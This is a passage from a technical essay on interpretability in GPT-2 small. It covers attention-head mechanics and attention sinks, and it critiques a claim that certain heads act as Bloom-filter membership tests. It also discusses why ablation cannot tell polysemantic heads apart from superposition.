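# Behavioural function and causal necessity in attention heads that take part in several computations

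## Background: attention heads, superposition and ablation

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 of them. To find out what a head is for, researchers usually look at where it attends on chosen inputs. This gives its behavioural function, a description of how its attention or output varies with the input. They also remove the head and measure how much worse the model gets at some task, which gives the head's causal necessity for that task. The second result is not always a reliable check on the first, because a head can be necessary for tasks that its behavioural function doesn't explain. This seems to be true of a few early heads in GPT-2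 small. They attend as if they tested whether the current token has occurred before, but removing them also damages predictions in sentences that repeat no noun, verb or adjective.

Most of the direct evidence on such heads comes from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size. Both are tiny and old by 2026 standards.

### Tokens, the residual stream and one head

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. GPT-2 starts by giving each position a vector, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its place in the sequence. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it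 to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

Only the attention part of a layer moves information between positions; the other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position by itself. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers number both from zero, so L1H11 is the last head of the second layer.

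Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, project the residual stream from its 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small down to the head's 64, and $W_O$ projects back up. Leaving aside a rescaling step and some constant terms, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

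The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well position $j$ matches position $i$. The middle expression, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights. The sums stop at $i$ because a position cannot attend to later positions.

The formula splits into two parts that we can study separately. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, sets the scores and so determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes, given the attention weights. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the current token influences the output only through the attention weights. If two different tokens give the same attention weight to an earlier position, they receive the same vector from it.

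### A six-token sentence

Suppose an attention head's QK circuit gives high scores to earlier copies of the current token, and its input is "One nurse paged the other nurse", with each word as one token. The table shows the head's attention from position 6 for this sentence and for the same sentence with "doctor" in place of the second "nurse". The scores are illustrative, and the weights are their softmax.

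| Position | Token | Score, last word "nurse" | Weight | Score, last word "doctor" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 3 | 25.5% | 3 | 80.1% |
| 2 | nurse | 4 | 69.4% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 3 | paged | 0 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 4 | the | 0 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 5 | other | 0 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 6 | (last word) | 0 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.0% |

With "nurse" in last place, the QK circuit picks out position 2. The OV circuit then takes the residual stream at each position, transforms it, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at position 6. About 69% of the weight in that sum falls on the earlier "nurse", so later layers can read from position 6 something about a word four places back. (Every token matches itself, so a pure test of identity would give position 6 the top score. The zero in the last row assumes that the head uses the positional part of the vectors to discount this.)

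In the "doctor" columns, no earlier token matches, but the head must still attend to something because its weights have to sum to one. Here it puts most of the weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the others.

Trained heads often put their spare attention weight on one token, which researchers call an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a widely discussed explanation, which is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one. A small experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The experimenters trained a one-layer, one-head model on a task that depends on a trigger token. At every position without the trigger, almost all the attention fell on position 1. When they replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one and kept everything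 else the same, the model did the task about as well and the sink did not form.

How much a resting head writes depends on what its OV circuit extracts from the position where it rests. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that the value vector ($W_V x_j$) at such default positions tends to be small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as approximately zero, in which case the head's output scales with the share of attention on all the other tokens. On that assumption, the output of the head in the table is scaled to about 75% for "nurse" and 20% for "doctor". The head therefore still writes something at "doctor", a blend of five tokens that has nothing to do with a repeat.

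Some newer designs let attention weights sum to something other than one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes one such design and reports much less attention to the first token in a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-2 and Pythia use the ordinary softmax.

### Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for this completion. Several types of head in their circuit recur in this literature. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of it, as from position 6 to position 2 in the nurse sentence. A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one, whatever token is there. An induction head attends to the token that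 came after the earlier copy ("paged", at position 3) and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

These names describe attention patterns, and an attention pattern can be a poor guide to what a head contributes. An induction head works only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written, at "paged", that "nurse" came before it. Someone looking only at the previous-token head would see it attend one step back and have no reason to connect it with repetition. A duplicate-token head's attention pattern also doesn't show what the head writes. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these heads write the position of the earlier copy. When they altered the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads together, performance on the task dropped sharply. They did not examine the weight matrices to confirm that the duplicate-token heads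 detect matches and copy positions in this way.

### Bloom filters

A membership test is a procedure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Burton Bloom proposed the Bloom filter in 1970 as a membership test that saves memory but sometimes gives wrong answers. Mitzenmacher sets out the standard analysis in *Compressed Bloom Filters*. The filter has $m$ bits, all initially 0, and $k$ hash functions, each of which maps any item to one of the $m$ bits as if at random. Adding an item sets its $k$ bits to 1, and testing an item checks its $k$ bits. If any of them is 0, the item is not in the set, because adding it would have set that bit to 1 and bits are never reset. A Bloom filter therefore has no false negatives. If all $k$ bits are 1, the filter reports that the item is in the set, but this can be a false positive because other items may together have set those bits.

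After $n$ items, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is $(1-1/m)^{kn}$, or roughly $e^{-kn/m}$. A false positive needs all $k$ bits of an absent item to be 1, which gives the false positive rate

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Suppose $m = 10$ and $k = 2$, and the hash functions send "nurse" to bits 1 and 6, "paged" to 4 and 6, and "other" to 4 and 9. Adding these three words sets bits 1, 4, 6 and 9. If "ward" goes to bits 1 and 7, the filter correctly returns no, because bit 7 is 0. If "doctor" goes to bits 1 and 9, the filter returns yes, although nobody added "doctor". The formula puts the false positive rate at about 20% for three items. For ten items in the same ten bits it is about 75%, and it approaches 100% as the filter fills. More memory lowers the rate quickly. With eight bits per item and the best choice of $k$, it is about 2%.

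An attention head that responds to repeats may make errors like a Bloom filter's, responding strongly to every true repeat and occasionally to a word that has not occurred before. But the head has a separate key vector ($W_K x_j$) for each earlier position, while a Bloom filter has one shared array of fixed size. The attention formula also doesn't guarantee a high score for a true repeat, whereas a Bloom filter always reports a match for an item that was added to it.

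### Superposition

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its vector space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

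Superposition causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up traces of the others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the model as a network that stores the features $f$ as $x = Wf$ and recovers them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each off-diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is then the amount by which one feature leaks into another. If five features are stored as unit vectors in a regular pentagon, a single active feature leaks 0.31 into each of its two neighbours and −0.81 into each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative leaks, and a suitable $b$ can cancel the positive ones as long as few features are active together. Sparsity makes such overlap less common. If each feature is active independently 10% of the time, an active feature is the only one active about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). Larger spaces can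 hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. Their result also concerns features that share dimensions, so the hypothesis that several computations share one attention head needs separate evidence.

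### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring what changes, often the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the text that actually follows. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, and pointed out that the value is arbitrary because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced outputs with their average over a reference set of sentences, which removes what varies across that set and keeps what stays the same. Both methods replace the head's whole output. Ablating the head from the nurse sentence therefore removes what it writes at a repeated "nurse" and also some or all of the blend it writes at "doctor". If later layers use that blend, predictions after "doctor" will get worse too.

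*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) identifies three heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small that attend selectively to earlier copies of the current token, and likens them to Bloom filters. When Balogh ablated his candidate heads, predictions got worse both on sentences that repeat a content word and on sentences that do not. The question is what we can conclude about the heads from these two findings.

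## What it shows that a head attends like a membership test

Almost all the evidence that these heads test for membership comes from attention weights. Balogh built 100 sentences in which a content word occurs twice, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", and wrote two variants of each. One variant replaces the second "doctor" with a synonym ("physician"). The other changes the second clause so that no content word repeats.

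Balogh ran these sentences through GPT-2 small and scored all 144 heads. A head's selectivity is its average attention from a repeated word to the first occurrence, divided by its average attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. Its miss rate is the share of repeats whose attention to the first occurrence is below 0.01. Its synonym ratio compares attention from "physician" to "doctor" with attention from a true repeat to its first occurrence. Balogh also measured selectivity on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

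| | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to first occurrence | 0.478 | 0.452 | 0.478 | 0.277 |
| Attention to random earlier position | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Selectivity (95% interval) | 146 (105–201) | 74 (54–101) | 53 (47–59) | 51 (42–61) |
| Miss rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Synonym ratio | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Selectivity on WikiText-103 | 49 | 54 | 23 | 15 |

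To count as a candidate, a head needed a selectivity above 3, a miss rate below 10% and an average attention to the first occurrence above 0.05. Only these four heads qualified, and the next highest selectivity was 2.7. A randomly initialised model with the same architecture had no such heads, so the pattern comes from training.

The low miss rates on these sentences are weaker evidence than they seem, because a head that spread its attention evenly over a ten-word sentence would also have a miss rate of 0%. It would give each word about 0.1, which is ten times the cut-off for a miss. The WikiText test is harder to pass by accident because its passages run to 256 tokens, and an even spread falls below 0.01 after the hundredth token. Across 35,998 pairs of a token and its earlier copy, the miss rate was still 0.0% for L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11, and 0.8% for L3H0. Selectivity was lower than on the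 constructed sentences, which Balogh attributes to frequently repeated words like "the" and "of". Ordinary heads from the same layers had an average selectivity of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues discovered duplicate-token heads in sentences with repeated names, but the candidate heads also respond to other repeated tokens. Balogh tested repeated nouns, verbs, adjectives and random tokens. On repeated words other than names, the candidate heads gave the earlier copy an average attention of 0.276, compared with 0.099 for other heads that score highly as duplicate-token heads.

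The same criteria pick out 3 of 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 of 720 in GPT-2 large and 4 of 144 in Pythia-160M, none of them in late layers. These counts are less secure than the result for GPT-2 small because the paper doesn't report a further control for these models. In GPT-2 small, that control led Balogh to withdraw one of the four candidates.

### Whether L1H11 is a Bloom filter

There is good evidence, then, that L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 attend selectively to earlier copies of the current token. The comparison with Bloom filters is a stronger claim. A Bloom filter gives more false positives as it fills up, so Balogh checked whether the heads do too. Each 200-token test sequence contained a prefix of $n$ unique tokens, five probe tokens that had not occurred before, and padding. Balogh kept the length fixed because an earlier version of the experiment had increased it along with $n$, which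 made it impossible to tell the two effects apart. A probe counted as a false positive if the head's total attention to the prefix exceeded 0.1.

| Unique tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 and three ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

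L0H1 and L0H5 hardly fill up, giving few false positives even with 180 tokens. Balogh finds this surprising, because a head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions and a 64-bit Bloom filter holding 180 items would have a false-positive rate above 94%. But a head has no shared array to fill. Its errors depend on how well its 64-dimensional key vectors separate one token from another and on how sharply the softmax concentrates attention on the best match, so we don't need a special mechanism to explain the low rate.

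L1H11 does show a rising curve. Balogh fitted the Bloom filter formula to it and got $m \approx 5$ bits and $k = 0.86$ hash functions, with $R^2 = 1.0$, which means that the formula accounts for essentially all the variation in the data. Putting these values back into the formula gives

$$n = 5: \quad \left(1 - e^{-0.86}\right)^{0.86} \approx 62.3\% \qquad\qquad n = 20: \quad \left(1 - e^{-3.44}\right)^{0.86} \approx 97.2\%$$

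Both are very close to the measured 62.7% and 97.3%. However, the curve has only five points, and three of them are at the 100% ceiling, where any saturating curve would end up. That leaves two informative points for a formula with two adjustable parameters, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed. The fitted $k$ of 0.86 is also hard to interpret, since a Bloom filter must have a whole number of hash functions. In the earlier experiment, the formula also matched L3H0's curve with $R^2 = 0.99$, even though Balogh later traced that curve to the changing sequence length.

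A softmax can produce the same curve without any filter. Suppose a new probe gives each unique token in the prefix $r$ times as much weight as it gives everything outside the prefix put together. Its total attention to the prefix is then

$$\frac{nr}{1 + nr}$$

which exceeds 0.1 as soon as $nr > 1/9$. If $r = 0.03$, four tokens are enough. Each token gets only a little attention, but the test adds the weights up, and with more tokens the sum passes the cut-off. If $r$ varies from probe to probe, different probes pass it at different values of $n$, and the false positive rate climbs smoothly to 100%. Fixing the length at 200 doesn't rule this out, because unique tokens and padding may draw different amounts of attention.

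The next table compares the Bloom filter formula with this softmax model, assuming that $r$ is log-normal with a median of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.87 in $\ln r$. These values were chosen to match the two informative points.

| Unique tokens | L1H11, measured | Bloom filter formula | Softmax model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | not tested | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
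| 20 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh's data can't separate the two. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/150, so there were probably 150 probes at each value of $n$, and the 62.7% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Balogh did compare the Bloom filter formula with several alternatives, including one based on softmax dilution, and the Bloom filter formula fit clearly better. But that comparison used the L3H0 data that turned out to be an artefact. Balogh still regards it as valid for L1H11 but concedes that five data points give it little statistical power. It would be more informative to test sequences with one or two unique tokens, where the predictions differ by more than ten percentage points, or to record the largest single attention weight in the prefix instead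 of the total.

Balogh's similarity experiment already counts somewhat against the Bloom filter account. It used 100 target words in sentences like "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed", and replaced the second occurrence with words of decreasing similarity to the target, such as "sections", "trilogy" and "sulfur". It measured similarity as the cosine similarity between GPT-2's input vectors for the two words, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Including those with synonyms and unrelated control words, there were 1,284 sentences.

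| | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at similarity 0.9, as a share of attention to an exact repeat | 17% | 44% | 50% | 53% |
| False positives at similarity 0.9 | 37% | 58% | 85% | 59% |
| False positives at similarity 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

At a similarity of 0.4, L1H11 gives a false positive for only 1% of words. If the five unique tokens in the capacity test were no more similar to the probes than that, and each triggered the head independently, they would produce false positives for at most about 5% of probes. The measured rate was 63%, so most of the false positives probably came from small weights adding up, or from attention to one position in the prefix regardless of the probe.

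We'd expect attention to decline smoothly as tokens become less similar in almost any head that matches tokens. Attention scores are dot products, so similar tokens tend to get similar scores, and the exponential in the softmax makes the decline steep. The decline is therefore weak evidence for Balogh's reading of it as a sign of a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a variant that Kirsch and Mitzenmacher proposed in 2006 to test whether an item is close to a member of a set. The experiment does establish that the heads differ in how exact a match they need. L0H5 responds to little besides the same token, while L1H11 also gives more than 0.1 of its attention to the original word for 15% of synonyms.

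### The dispute over L3H0

L3H0 looked like the best example of a Bloom filter until the fixed-length test, where it gave 100% false positives even with five unique tokens, as did three ordinary heads. Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to everything in the prefix whether or not it has seen the probe before, and reclassified it as a general "prefix-attention head". As part of this argument, Balogh wrongly claims that even a 5-bit Bloom filter would give under 50% false positives with five items. The formula gives at least about 62%, whatever the value of $k$.

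The new label also fits badly with the rest of the data. If L3H0 attended to all earlier words equally, each word in a ten-word sentence would get about 0.1 of its attention, but it gave 0.005 to a random earlier position and 0.277 to an earlier copy. Balogh also tested whether the four heads make false positives on the same probes, again with a cut-off of 0.1 for total attention to the prefix, and found only weak correlations between them. Of 600 probes, 19.7% triggered none of the four heads. If a head attended to the prefix regardless of the probe, all 600 would have triggered it.

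An attention sink would explain these results better. L3H0 may attend to an earlier copy when there is one and to the first token otherwise. If the first token counts as part of the prefix, the fixed-length test would record a false positive whenever the head defaults to that token. That would also explain why three ordinary heads, which nobody thinks test for membership, scored 100%. Measuring attention to the first token separately from attention to the rest of the prefix would show whether this explanation is right.

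Wang and colleagues had classified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head in 2022. They gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and averaged each head's attention from a token in the second half to its copy 100 positions earlier. L3H0 and L0H1 were both in the top three. Balogh reports using the same procedure to rank the heads by a duplicate-token score, but L3H0 came 50th out of 144. Balogh doesn't describe the inputs for this ranking, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Possible reasons include the distance between the copies, the choice of names or random tokens, and whether each sequence begins with a special start token that a head can attend to by default.

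A third approach is to study what heads write. In *We Inspected Every Head in GPT-2 Small Using SAEs So You Don't Have To*, Krzyzanowski, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the combined head outputs of each layer. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. For each head, they took the ten features it contributes to most, judging by the SAE's weights, and looked for a common theme in the texts that activate those features.

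| | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balogh: selectivity on constructed sentences | 146 | 74 | 53 | 51 |
| Balogh: rank by duplicate-token score | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 50th |
| Wang and colleagues: repeated random tokens | top three | not named | not named | top three |
| Krzyzanowski and colleagues: top ten output features | top six capture "of" | nine for duplicate tokens | no entry | eight for duplicate tokens |

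Only one of these tests counts against L3H0, the one whose inputs are unknown, so on balance it seems right to call L3H0 a duplicate-token head. L0H1 is the exception in the last row. It scores very highly on all three measures of attention, but its main output features concern the word "of" rather than repetition. Krzyzanowski and colleagues caution that ten features is a small sample, that the weights are an imperfect way to choose them, and that they spent little time on each head. L0H1 may therefore still write something about repeats, but its result shows that a head with a high duplicate-token score can have an output that appears to be about something else.

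A head's label can depend on the inputs used to test it, even when a single research group does all the tests. Wang and colleagues found that L0H10 attends from a repeated name to its earlier copy, though less cleanly than the other duplicate-token heads. On repeated random tokens, it did not stand out. On ordinary web text, it attended strongly to the current token, and also to an earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name. Testing only on random tokens would have missed the head's response to repeated names, while a researcher who used only sentences about names might have taken it for a general repeat detector.

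Induction heads raise the same problem. HeadVis, a tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, finds them with an induction score that averages a head's attention over literal repeats. The score is a proxy, and it doesn't measure the "fuzzy" induction that the tool's developers also describe, in which a head matches features and the tokens themselves can differ. Calling a head a "duplicate-token head" or an "induction head" is therefore shorthand for a result on particular inputs, and two papers can use the same label for different results.

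### What the heads write

Even if everyone agreed on where these heads attend, we would not know what they write. For heads in layer 0, we can work out part of the answer by hand, because no earlier layer has processed the text. The residual stream at position $i$ is just $x_i = t_i + p_i$, the token vector plus the position vector.

Write $M = W_O W_V$ for the OV circuit, and ignore normalisation for now. A head that attends only to the current token writes $M(t_i + p_i)$. Now suppose that the same token also occurred at an earlier position $j$, so that $t_j = t_i$, and that the head moves a share $a$ of its attention from the current token to the earlier copy. Its output changes by

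$$a\,M(x_j - x_i) = a\,M(t_j + p_j - t_i - p_i) = a\,M(p_j - p_i)$$

The token vectors cancel, leaving only a difference between two positions. In "One nurse paged the other nurse", a head might move half its attention from the second "nurse" back to the first. It writes a transformed copy of "nurse" with or without this shift, so only the positional part of its output changes, even though the shift would look like a strong response to a repeat. Likewise, at "doctor" in the other version of the sentence, the head writes a transformed copy of "doctor".

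Normalisation makes the cancellation approximate. GPT-2 rescales each position's vector before a head uses it, and the scale depends on the token and position vectors together. The two copies of "nurse" are therefore scaled by slightly different amounts, which leaves a small multiple of $M t_i$.

The result is very different if the attention comes from somewhere else. Suppose the head normally attends to the first token, where the value vector is close to zero. It then writes almost nothing at a new word and about $a\,M(t_i + p_j)$ at a repeat, so later layers could detect the repeat from the size of the output alone. The two heads could have the same attention to earlier copies, selectivity and miss rates, yet this one's output would clearly mark repeats, while the other would write a version of the current token at every position, with a small positional change at repeats.

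It matters which of these describes L0H1 and L0H5, because a head that writes a version of the current token everywhere could be useful on any text. Balogh's measurements give some indirect evidence. In the fixed-length test, L0H1 gave the prefix at most 0.1 of its attention for at least 96% of new probes, and L0H5 did so for over 99%. Attention weights sum to one, so for those probes at least 0.9 went elsewhere, such as to the probe itself, padding or a start token outside the prefix.

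The attention at repeats also suggests that L0H1 and L0H5 score tokens purely by whether they match the current one. Such a head would match the current token as well as the earlier copy, so each should get a little under half of the attention. On average, L0H1 gives an earlier copy 0.478 and L0H5 gives it 0.452. Wang and colleagues observed that L0H10 attends strongly to the current token, so at least one head in this layer behaves partly in this way. This evidence is not conclusive, because a head that splits its attention between the earlier copy and a start token could produce the same averages.

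Evidence about the outputs is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that altering the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads hurt performance badly. Replacing those outputs with ones from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of altering the later heads that read from them. So for this task, the heads' useful contribution is position and hardly depends on the token's identity, as the cancellation in layer 0 would lead us to expect. But L0H1 was altered together with L3H0 and two induction heads, so the result doesn't isolate L0H1. It also doesn't show what these heads contribute to other tasks. For example, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* that L0H1 is important when GPT-2 small continues sequences of numbers or months, although their prompts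 also repeat other words.

The SAE results suggest that the two heads may differ. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports features that activate on the second instance of a token, so information about repeats appears in the output of some attention layers. Nine of L0H5's top ten features are of this kind, which suggests that its output changes noticeably at a repeat. L0H1's "of" features are closer to what we would expect if it writes a transformed copy of the current token. If so, the positional part of its output may still be enough for later layers to detect a repeat, but most of what it writes would be the same without one.

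The measurements needed to check this are simple, and most could be made on Balogh's sentences. One would record how much attention L0H1 and L0H5 give to the current token, the earlier copy and the first token, both for each repeated word and for the new word that replaces it in the matched sentence. The cancellation applies if attention to the current token falls by about as much as attention to the earlier copy rises, but not if attention to the first token falls instead.

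The next step would be to measure the change in the head's output. In layer 0 this can be calculated exactly, because once the attention weights and the normalisation are fixed, the output is a sum of token terms and position terms. One could then compare the size of the positional change $a\,M(p_j - p_i)$ with that of the head's whole output. If the change is tiny, the head writes nearly the same vector whether or not the word has occurred before, however selective its attention looks. If it is large, one could investigate which later components use it.

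The calculation doesn't apply to L1H11 or L3H0. By layer 1, earlier heads and an MLP have added to the residual stream, so the stream at the first "nurse" may contain information about the preceding words that is missing at the second. A head that attends from the second to the first could pick up this information, but its attention pattern doesn't show whether it does, so one has to compare these heads' outputs directly.

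Balogh describes the results as behavioural. In the attention data, L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 in GPT-2 small give an earlier copy of the current token at least 20 times as much attention as they give in the comparison cases without a repeat. This holds on the constructed sentences and on WikiText passages of up to 256 tokens. Showing that the heads pass information to the rest of the model about whether a token has occurred before would also require knowing what they write and what later layers do with it.

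## How one attention head can take part in several computations

An attention head can match repeated words and also do something unrelated to repetition, because each of its attention scores is a sum of many terms. Suppose the residual stream at position $i$ is a sum of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a$, where $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is how strongly it is active there. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

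$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, \frac{u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_b}{8}$$

Each term pairs a feature at the current position with a feature at the earlier one. It is zero unless both features are active and the QK circuit connects them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this expansion to explain where heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend. They take the features from SAEs and add terms for a constant bias and for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

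A head has room for many unrelated terms. If $q_r$ and $k_r$ are the $r$-th rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, written as column vectors, then

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{r=1}^{64} q_r k_r^\top$$

Each of the 64 pieces compares one direction at the current position with one direction at the earlier position. A same-token test needs many pieces because it must distinguish thousands of tokens, while connecting closing brackets to opening brackets needs only one. A head could therefore use one piece for brackets and still match tokens almost as well as with all 64.

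### A head with two terms

Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to the first token, 9 to an earlier copy of the current token, and 0 to everything else. A bracket term adds 8 to the score of an opening bracket when the current token is a closing bracket. This term is an invented example, not a finding about Balogh's heads. The table shows where the head attends from the last token of four inputs. Each input is six tokens long, counting every word, number and bracket as one token.

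| Input | Active terms | First token | Earlier copy | Opening bracket | All other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse paged the other nurse | same-token | 4.7% | 95.2% | – | under 0.1% |
| One nurse paged the other doctor | neither | 98.8% | – | – | 1.2% |
| Ann paged Lee (nurse) | bracket | 11.9% | – | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1) Ann (nurse) | both | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% | under 0.1% |

A researcher who tested this head only on the first two inputs would find a nearly perfect repeat detector. The head gives 95.2% of its attention to the earlier "nurse", but at "doctor" it gives only about 0.24% to each earlier word after the first. Its selectivity is about 390, higher than that of any of Balogh's heads. The bracket term does not affect this result because it is exactly zero in any sentence without brackets. Testing more such sentences would therefore narrow the confidence interval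 but not reveal the bracket term.

Testing on ordinary text, which contains brackets, might not reveal it either. A test limited to repeated tokens would count the last input as a success, because the earlier closing bracket gets 70.5% of the attention. The third input contains no repeat, so the test would use it only as a comparison case, and a randomly chosen earlier position would usually not be the opening bracket. Yet removing the head could clearly damage the model's predictions after "(nurse)", and both findings would correctly describe the same head.

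In the last input, the two terms also compete. The opening bracket scores 8 in both bracketed inputs, but its share of the attention drops from 88.0% to 25.9% because the earlier closing bracket scores 9. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which breaks down each score, although the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the others. They therefore have to search by hand for terms that matter because they suppress attention to other positions.

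Competition affects what the head writes too. With $M = W_O W_V$ as before, the head's output on the last input is roughly

$$0.705\,M x_2 + 0.259\,M x_4 + 0.035\,M x_1$$

The head has only one OV circuit, so it transforms the closing bracket at position 2 and the opening bracket at position 4 with the same matrix, $M$. Later layers can separate the two contributions if $M$ sends them in different directions; otherwise, those layers receive a mixture.

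Two terms can also favour the same position, in which case their scores add up. Kamath and colleagues found this when Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary". The heads that retrieve "Sue" match "Mary" at the current position with "the token after Mary" at the earlier one. They also match a feature for names of aunts and uncles with itself. The cross terms between "Mary" and the aunt feature were weak, so the two matches are separate.

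They also tested whether such terms affect the model's answer. In a similar text about Aunt Sally, they reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only inside the QK circuits of the 3–10% of heads most responsible for copying the name. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

### Superposition, polysemantic heads and widely used outputs

Researchers often speak of "superposition" or "polysemanticity" whenever a head matters for several tasks. At least three different situations fit that description.

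In attention superposition, a layer carries out more attention units than it has heads. An attention unit is one elementary operation of reading and writing between positions. Units share heads, and a unit may be spread over several heads, so that no single head contains it. A polysemantic head has several unrelated behaviours of its own on different inputs, like the head with the bracket term. A head with a widely used output does only one thing, but many later computations depend on the result. An example would be a layer 0 head that writes a version of the current token at every position, as L0H1 may do.

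| | Attention superposition | Polysemantic head | Widely used output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head's attention across inputs | a mixture of partial patterns | a few distinct patterns | one pattern |
| How to get a cleaner description | combine parts of several heads | split this head | trace which later components read the output |
| Effect of removing the head | several units lose part of their signal | each of its behaviours disappears | every computation that reads the output suffers |

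The concepts of superposition and polysemantic heads overlap. If all twelve heads in a layer have three behaviours each, the layer has 36 units in twelve heads, which is superposition in the loosest sense. Superposition goes further in the toy models discussed below, where the units are combinations of heads. Researchers can study a polysemantic head by itself if they use enough varied inputs, but a unit spread over three heads will look incomplete if they study only one of them.

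As the last row of the table shows, ablation can't distinguish between the three situations. Removing the head would hurt several tasks in all of them, so Balogh's ablation result fits each one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models* (2025), a study of image models, nevertheless defines a head as polysemantic if disabling it has a large enough effect on how the model represents more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape. A head with a single general operation could easily meet this definition. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses a head with several context-dependent functions as an example of superposition in attention, but that description would fit a polysemantic head that shares nothing with its neighbours equally well.

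### What the toy models established

The idea of attention superposition comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, and the first of them turned out to have a simpler explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". They chose rules that share the same A, for example:

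- 0 earlier, now 1: predict 4
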